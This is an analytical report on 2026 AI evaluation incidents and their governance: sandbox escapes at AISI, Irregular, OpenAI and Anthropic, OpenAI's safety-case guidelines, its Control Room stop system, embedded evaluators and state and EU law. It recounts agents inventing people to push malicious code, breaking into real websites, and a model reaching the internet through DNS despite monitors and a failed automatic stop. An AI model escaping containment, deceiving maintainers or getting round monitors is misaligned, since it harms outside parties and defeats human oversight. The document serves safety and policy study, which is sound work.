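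Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of the actions, and Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records unauthorised behaviour in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

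AISI had left its sandbox open to the internet, so an agent that went online had not escaped. The institute had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. Chemical plants have management of change procedures to prompt that kind of review. AISI had kept its usual settings, but running a much more capable model in them was a significant change.

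The instructions were also faulty, and in some runs they led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not succeed without going outside the exercise. This does not fully explain the behaviour, since agents acted similarly in some runs with correct instructions. The institute has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each test, and it is adding checks that every task has a legitimate solution.

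A much simpler check would have helped at Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that Irregular had told models they had no internet access when a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into that website. A reviewer could have caught the error by trying the connection before the test began, much as an operator checks that a valve is shut.

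In October, Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic cut off access even though it considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the summer's cybersecurity incidents. The change removes the most direct route to outside harm, but Anthropic loses some evidence about how Claude behaves on real websites.

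### Measuring an ability while restraining it

Evaluators have good reason to turn safeguards off. If a model refuses to attack a test system, or a classifier blocks the attempt, the evaluator learns little about whether the model could have succeeded. Criminals may be able to get around the same safeguards. Transformer, an AI news site, pointed out after the Hugging Face attack that AISI had already found general-purpose ways to bypass GPT-5.6's safeguards. A developer that tested only the restrained model could therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with it and choose protections that were too weak.

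The same argument applies, less strongly, to internet access. AISI allowed it because a human attacker could download tools and look things up, and a model without it might do worse in the test than in a real attack. A plant can often avoid this difficulty by testing its pipes with water before it lets in any chlorine, but an evaluator who wants to measure a model's dangerous ability has no harmless substitute for it.

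But an evaluator can remove the safeguards that stop a model from showing an ability while keeping those that contain the model. A classifier that blocks the model from writing an attack would spoil the measurement, but a sealed network or a monitor for escape attempts usually would not. A developer can also review the containment separately, before it knows anything about the model's score.

In August, Anthropic asked the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. It asked them to have the model try to break out first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. They were also to confirm that each task is solvable in principle and state in the instructions which systems the model may attack. Anthropic also asked that a monitor given these limits alert a person and end the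 run if the model exceeds them.

Anthropic briefly paused its own cybersecurity evaluations while it introduced similar measures. It also searched the records of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none had led to the compromise of an outside system. Evaluation resumed with the measures in place, which supports the view that containment and measurement are largely separable.

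They are not completely separable. Asking a model to escape is itself a dangerous test, and the first attempt has to rely on containment that nobody has tested against that model. Requiring solvable tasks is also awkward at the frontier, because tasks that no model has solved may provide the best evidence of a sudden improvement. Even a carefully tested sandbox may have a flaw that only the next model can find.

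For that reason, a containment review also has to cover what happens if containment fails. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alarm, but the unauthorised activity had begun up to three days earlier. The institute had no monitoring designed to track the test as it ran. At OpenAI, more than eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alarm on 19 July.

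## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced this pause on 18 August, but the pause had begun in late July, according to the Fortune report *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

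OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it trained and tested models at a smaller scale to check their behavior and the safeguards. Smaller runs can reveal a faulty monitor, but a model trained at full scale may have abilities that none of them produced.

In August the company also set a rule for pausing jobs. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, before the rule,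 the staff who traced an alarm to ExploitGym had let the evaluation continue.

### The assumption that failed on 20 September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training received clues from a public blog post and had to identify the author. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it found another route through DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses. This let it send questions to a public chatbot.

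*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) recounts the details from OpenAI's incident report. The model first asked for the capital of France to confirm that the route worked. It then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues about the author, and four asked how to search the web, open websites or find another way out. The answers were mostly unhelpful, and the model told its user that it could not identify the author.

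The harm was slight compared with July, but OpenAI's safety case for this work had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", which was false. The case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, which was only partly true. The monitor detected this run within 15 minutes, but when staff searched the records, they found other requests that had reached the internet and that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were, sometimes because the model had obtained nothing useful from them. OpenAI also had a separate detector for unusual DNS traffic, but it had been configured to ignore the environment where the run took place.

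A safety case can still hold if one of its assumptions is false, provided another safeguard limits the damage. Here the second safeguard was an alarm, which is useful only if a person or an automated system then stops the run. OpenAI's public summary of the case does not cover that step, although Zinner notes that the full internal document may have.

### Whether the emergency stop failed

OpenAI's training run should have stopped automatically after the alert, but it did not. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes after it appeared, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's "kill switch failed", which is roughly right but could suggest that staff tried to stop the model and couldn't.

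According to OpenAI's incident report, the failure of the automatic stop led "to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The manual stop worked once somebody decided to use it. The faults were in the automatic trigger and the staff's response. Staff may have assumed that the system had judged the run harmless because it let the run continue. If the alert had the highest priority, they also missed the August deadline by about two hours.

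OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and other tool use by its most capable models. Kahn concluded that the improvements after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. This is true of the network controls, but monitoring had improved a great deal since July, when the alarm took more than eleven days.

日本時事新聞 dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI promised that before resuming it would confirm that it had closed the gap and try again to defeat its own safeguards. It added two independent layers of blocking to the DNS route and new alerts for suspicious traffic, and tested the alerts. It was less specific about how it would repair the automatic stop.

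OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead, even though the training process had already penalised the escape. This was more cautious than its approach in July, when it restarted evaluations with a model that had already learned to look for ways to escape. In choosing a new run, OpenAI acknowledged that a penalty in training does not reliably prevent a behaviour.

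### The guidelines of 28 September

During the second pause, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. In the post, it calls for documentation before a developer continues a reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a fuller account by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, reports that the requirement also covers starting one. Including runs already under way is important because the model changes as it trains, so an approval given at the start soon becomes out of date.

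The documentation has three technical parts. The part on alignment covers how staff check the training material and the software that scores the model's attempts. Staff should use AI agents to find and repair faulty tasks that let a model earn a reward by cheating, and should track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit them. These checks address one cause of the July attack, since OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them.

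The part on containment covers the sandbox and the computers it runs on. It calls for several layers of protection and continual attempts to break through them. Staff must also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did during training, evaluation and internal use. Under the part on monitoring, the developer must be able to detect known kinds of misbehaviour with few misses and must set a deadline for responding to priority alerts. If nobody acknowledges such an alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

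That last rule would not have stopped the run on 20 September, because a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The August rule suits such a case better because it requires staff to resolve the alarm, not just acknowledge it. A developer needs both rules, since nobody may respond to an alert, or the person who does may be unsure what to do.

After the team writes its case, another staff member writes a dissent report. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. The dissent report is a good answer to the objection that a persuasive document can create false assurance. A dissenter at Institute might have asked why the checklist described the operating procedures as adequate when the crew had only an unapproved draft.

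The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run alone. The Preparedness Framework has no such veto, so the guidelines make it considerably easier for one worried leader to stop work. They all still work for a company that wants the run to succeed, however. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the leaders responsible for a run should also be held accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and the response to any incident. This may encourage caution, depending on how much the same reviews reward them for finishing the model.

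Finally, the team needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. This resembles management of change, but employers normally use that procedure for changes they intend to make, while OpenAI's plan covers situations where only people's knowledge has changed. IT之家 adds that a developer should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or scoring other models, so that it can remove the model's influence.

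### What OpenAI tested before resuming

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the company's new training environment. OpenAI had taken the environment offline, put several barriers around it and set its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a job from the real one beneath), reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated from each other.

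The July attack had depended on both unauthorised internet access and communication between agents. The models found such weaknesses again even though OpenAI had been strengthening the environment since the summer, which shows that the test was serious. The test can't show how many weaknesses remain. Engineers usually test a pipe well above its operating pressure, but OpenAI can't test a sandbox with a model much stronger than the best it has. It can partly make up for this by giving the attacking models more computing power and telling them to escape, an instruction that models in ordinary training don't receive.

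The public learned of these results three weeks after the pause ended, so only OpenAI could have used them to judge beforehand whether it should restart.

### The 35-second stop and the three stages

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November, announced a central system, also called Control Room, for stopping research jobs. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how it works. When the monitoring software determines that a job must stop, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. Stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because that software stores permissions briefly before checking them again. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

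If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. Plants use the same principle in valves that close when they lose power. The stop also doesn't depend on each researcher having written one into their own program.

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an instruction. A faster switch alone would have saved very little time in September, so the automatic link from the monitor to the switch is the more important repair. The system blocks the model's output, so a program that an agent has already started could presumably keep running until somebody ends it.

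On 18 November, OpenAI published its three-stage system, with reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company relies on different safeguards at each stage. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it now pages the security team and automatically stops the job.

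Containment is less useful once employees use a model for their ordinary work, so OpenAI tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and replays past coding tasks to see how it tends to behave. It also applies the same software safeguards against cyber and biological misuse to its employees as to the public. This is stricter than Google DeepMind's framework, which requires protections against misuse only before external deployment.

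A reinforcement learning run starts within the research stage, so the reviews between stages come too late to cover its start. Only the documentation in the September guidelines comes at the point when a plant would hold its pre-startup safety review.

### Matching the four confirmations

The table compares OpenAI's measures with the four confirmations in the US plant rule. The last row covers the decision itself, which the plant rule leaves to the employer.

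| Plant rule | Closest measure at OpenAI | No counterpart reported at OpenAI | Absent from the plant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and equipment match the design specifications | Layers of containment, which models try to break through | A specification of what the model should be able to do | Deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment |
| Safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate | Deadlines for alerts, automatic pauses and Control Room | A list of the procedures that every run needs | A deadline for answering an alarm |
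| A hazard analysis is complete and its recommendations resolved, or a modification has met the management of change requirements | The safety case, the dissent report and the plan to stop if the case fails | A duty to resolve every recommendation | A dissent report |
| Every employee involved in operating the process has completed training | None | Training for the people who operate a run and answer its alerts | Performance reviews that cover safety |
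| No confirmation about who decides | A separate veto for each senior reviewer | Legal force | A named person with the right to refuse |

Of the missing confirmations, the one on staff training may be the easiest to supply. Alignment training can't take its place, because it changes the model and doesn't prepare the people in charge of it. The confusion on 20 September was a problem of staff preparation. A plant reviewer would ask whether the operators had practised an emergency shutdown, including one in which the automatic system fails. OpenAI could ask the same about its on-call staff before each run.

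The third row is weaker than it looks because the training team must respond to a dissent report, but the response can be a rebuttal. A plant may also decline a recommendation, but it has to justify doing so. At OpenAI, the senior reviewers would have to judge whether the team's reply was good enough.

### What is in force

OpenAI described the August isolation and monitoring rules as requirements, although it was still moving many jobs to the new environments and kept those jobs paused until they were moved. Control Room already covers all research jobs that use frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to the remaining research jobs. The reviews between stages are also company policy, and none of these measures depends on the September guidelines.

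OpenAI worded the guidelines as what "should be required" and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company was reportedly already putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them over the following weeks. The vetoes and dissent reports are therefore more than proposals, but OpenAI has not published a completed safety case that would let outsiders see how they work.

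OpenAI also uses the term "safety case" in two ways. The September run had a document called a safety case, and at least one of its central assumptions was wrong. In its guidelines, OpenAI reserves the term for a comprehensive argument of the kind used in other industries, which it does not think it can yet produce to the same standard.

### The comparison with aviation and nuclear power

OpenAI attributes the difference to "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This explanation is reasonable for some parts of a training safety case but not for others.

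The failures on 20 September involved three things that OpenAI controlled: the DNS service, the detector that ignored it and the automatic stop that did not work. Engineers could have tested all three before the run with methods that other industries have used for decades. The failures had little to do with new AI abilities. Zinner quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who calls containment failures "as simple as engineering" and thinks AI developers should put far more of their resources into checking their work. He is largely right about this part of the problem, and AI developers have no good reason to accept a lower standard than aircraft makers do.

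OpenAI had penalised the escape in training, and the model escaped anyway. A model changes continually during training, so evidence about how last week's version behaved may not apply to this week's. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can collect evidence from thousands of flights because the design stays much the same for years.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers handle a more ordinary system. They draw a boundary around everything the designer is responsible for, specify the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually consider harm from its intended use rather than from an attack. Under this approach, the DNS service clearly belonged inside OpenAI's boundary. But the approach is poorly suited to a system that may look for a way across the boundary, because the engineers must then treat their own product as a possible attacker.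 Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI soon raises unsolved scientific questions.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case's claim to a given context. In one respect, a training run should be an easier context than a public release, because the developer chooses the tasks, owns the computers and can end the run at any time. The case can therefore claim only that the model cannot escape and that the developer will stop it quickly if it does. It does not have to show that the model is safe in general.

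Critics doubt that even good procedures would hold back a dangerous model. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of causing serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under pressure to approve, and companies could carry on as before with a stamp of approval. Westover also objects that checking a model only at deployment may be too late.

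OpenAI's guidelines partly address the objection about timing because they apply during training. The objection about approval applies more strongly to them than to the schemes Westover criticises, because OpenAI's own leaders hold the vetoes, while those schemes let outside auditors halt development. The limited claim about containment is still useful because people can test it and find it false, as happened in September. It becomes harder to support as models get better at escaping, because the developer needs attackers at least as capable as the model it is about to train.

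## Outside evaluators and who may say no

At OpenAI, the people who can veto a training run are senior employees of the company. Developers increasingly cite outside evaluators as evidence that someone independent has checked a model. The value of this check depends on whether the evaluator can see the evidence, publish findings or block deployment. An evaluator with excellent access may still need permission to publish and may have no power to block deployment.

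### Testing before a release

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, are two government bodies that test models for developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, OpenAI reported working with both, and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final release candidates.

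Neither government body licenses models, so neither can refuse a release. OpenAI treats outside evaluators' results as additional evidence and makes the release decision itself.

METR, a nonprofit, is in the same position. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version and a "railfree" version, presumably with safeguards removed. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI answered questions about its risk claims. METR published a similar pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

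Testers often have little time. Apollo Research had only three days with Astra, which left little time to follow up a surprising result. By contrast, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on only OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

Outside testers have also needed the developer's permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with testers, which required them to get written approval for any publication. The contracts treated their own terms as confidential, along with results from any model still unreleased on the planned publication date. If OpenAI had shelved a model because of an alarming test result, the tester would therefore have needed its permission to tell the public why. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and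 accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results.

Testers can influence a decision they cannot block. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, outside reviewers spent several weeks examining how the company had estimated what a malicious user could train the model to do. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and explained why it declined some of the recommendations. The US plant rule treats recommendations from a hazard analysis in much the same way.

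A test of the finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester who receives only the model can't inspect those. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to address these problems by assessing developers periodically, regardless of when they released models. The developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose.

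### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, with access closer to that of its staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them, citing as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access".

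The METR team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their risk analyses, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can require redactions.

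These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

In its first large study with the deeper access, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models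 at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence. Anthropic had redacted nothing under the old terms, but the earlier reviewers had seen far less that was worth hiding.

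The arrangement also produced a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Few companies would volunteer such a finding about themselves. METR published it on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned, which was too late to inform the original decision, though it could inform later ones.

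In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to the company's, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre which hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

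The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access. The embarrassment this would cause gives METR some protection. METR also doesn't depend on fees from Anthropic, and in August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. But the risk of embarrassment is most likely to deter an obvious breach, and a company could instead let an evaluator's access shrink gradually.

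Financial independence may be harder to maintain as the field grows. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

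### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms. Apollo Research and Transluce also published their own accounts, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

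| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports. OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
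| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers who analyse the model's internal activity | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some lessons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors planned | Checkpoints, training and evaluation records, and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
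| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, past transcripts and safety case documents | Editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results about internal-only models |

Goodfire's agreement is the least like an outside check, because the main readers of Goodfire's findings are the people whose work it examines. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence.

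The restriction on Transluce matters because OpenAI never planned to release the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal-only model, it could not publish the result, but it could report it to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These conversations may be the best source of information on undocumented habits like those at Institute.

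### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Critics argue that these agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

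OpenAI replied that it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the most important safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that OpenAI expects the relationships to deepen. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. He welcomes the programme but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

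The critics are right that OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had pledged. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and a lack of industry standards doesn't explain the shortfall. Even so, the agreements improve on the 2025 contracts, which made their own terms confidential. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions it works under, and Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

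### Outside checks at a chemical plant

A plant's pre-startup review team usually consists of its own employees, so it is no more independent than the staff who approve a model at an AI developer. The compliance audit, due every three years, can also be internal unless a serious accident has triggered the EPA's requirement for an outside auditor. Contractors or insurers may take part in a review, but the federal rule doesn't require them to.

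Government agencies mostly get involved after startup. OSHA can inspect the plant and examine its records, then cite and fine the employer. The company can contest a citation but can't redact it. If a plant poses an imminent danger and the employer will not act, OSHA can ask a federal court to halt the work. After a serious accident, the Chemical Safety Board decides what to investigate and publishes its findings, although it can't impose fines.

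At startup, a plant has little more outside supervision than an AI developer, but the plant's owner does not choose its inspectors, approve their staff or limit what they can examine. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, had a limited remit.

A regulator with legal authority may still not check thoroughly. OSHA, for example, did not verify Bayer's corrections at the Institute plant. An evaluator embedded there for months might have noticed that some of the corrections were inadequate.

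### Internal auditors

Jonas Schuett proposes internal audit as a different kind of check in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board of directors rather than to the executives whose work they examine. At an AI developer, they could test whether risk controls work in practice, give the board a more accurate picture of risk, and receive concerns from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can gain undue influence over such a team and that audits slow work down.

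An internal auditor could have access that OpenAI's assessors lack, including Slack and unplanned conversations with any employee. This would help the auditor find faults like the misconfigured detector and the failed automatic stop of 20 September. OpenAI's dissent reports are partly similar, but a dissenter writes for the leaders who will decide whether the run goes ahead, while an auditor would answer to the directors above them.

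The public may never see an internal auditor's findings. Being inside a company also doesn't ensure that an auditor looks in the right place, as BP's 2004 audit at Texas City showed. Internal audit is therefore better as a supplement to outside evaluation than as a replacement.

### Whether an outsider should be able to stop a start

No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has announced that it can stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions. One answer is to give evaluators a reliable route to people who can say no. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends clear escalation mechanisms, continuous assessment, and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce already has such a route because it can take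 concerns directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision.

A full veto would be harder to justify at present. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify or falsify. An evaluator who blocked a release on such limited evidence would be replacing the developer's uncertain judgement with its own. A veto would also give the developer a reason to choose an evaluator unlikely to object.

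This objection is weaker against a veto over conditions that anyone can check. An outsider does not need a theory of alignment to establish that a sandbox has an open connection to the internet, that nobody is monitoring an evaluation or that the emergency stop failed its last test. A developer could agree not to start a run until an evaluator has confirmed that such conditions are met. It would lose little, because it should want to know about an open connection before the run starts anyway.

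## Which event triggers the duty in California, New York and European Union law

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union mostly require developers to explain how they manage severe risks and to send or publish certain documents. They do not require a regulator to approve a training run or a release. The laws have several triggers, the clearest of which come at release, whereas a US chemical plant's review has only one, the entry of a listed chemical into new or significantly changed equipment.

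### California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for reinforcement learning and any other later training. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

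*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the text of the law, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer therefore does not deploy a model by letting its own employees use it or by sending METR a copy to test. But Anthropic seems to have deployed Mythos Preview in April, when it gave selected partners access.

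A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A system card can serve as the report. Because the developer may publish the report on release, outsiders may have no time to read it and object before the model is deployed.

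SB 53 is less precise about internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". This is the closest California comes to requiring a review before staff use a model, but the law does not define "extensively", and the company decides what the review involves.

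A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries under California's public records law. Six weeks of internal use, as with Mythos Preview, could fall entirely between two summaries.

SB 53 also leaves unclear whether an evaluation counts as internal use. It does not define the term, but its definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment separately, which suggests that a test during development may not be "use". If it is not, an evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in would not by itself require a transparency report or a summary to the state.

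A developer might still have to report such an event, because it must send the same office an incident report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. Most incidents on the law's list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether the July attack met that description is debatable, since the agents' main victim was another company.

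### New York

As of early December 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition of "deploy", its transparency report requirement and most of its wording on internal use.

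New York is stricter about some deadlines. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. It must also send summaries of internal-use assessments to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. In California, a developer that wants a different schedule only has to notify the state.

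In New York, a large developer also may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, so this requirement applies well before release. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The developer normally renews it every two years and does not need a new one for each model. The requirement is therefore closer to a business registration than to a training licence or a safety review, though the office can write rules that require more information.

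### The European Union

The main trigger in the EU's AI Act is "placing on the market", which *Article 3* defines as first making a model available on the Union market. This means supplying it, possibly for free, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity.

The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Developers can know beforehand because they allocate computing power well in advance, according to *Recital 112*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages. A developer could therefore have to notify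 the Commission before training finishes, or even before it starts.

The EU therefore learns of a particular model earlier than California or New York does. But the notification only establishes that the model is large enough to fall under the rules, and the developer can continue training without a reply.

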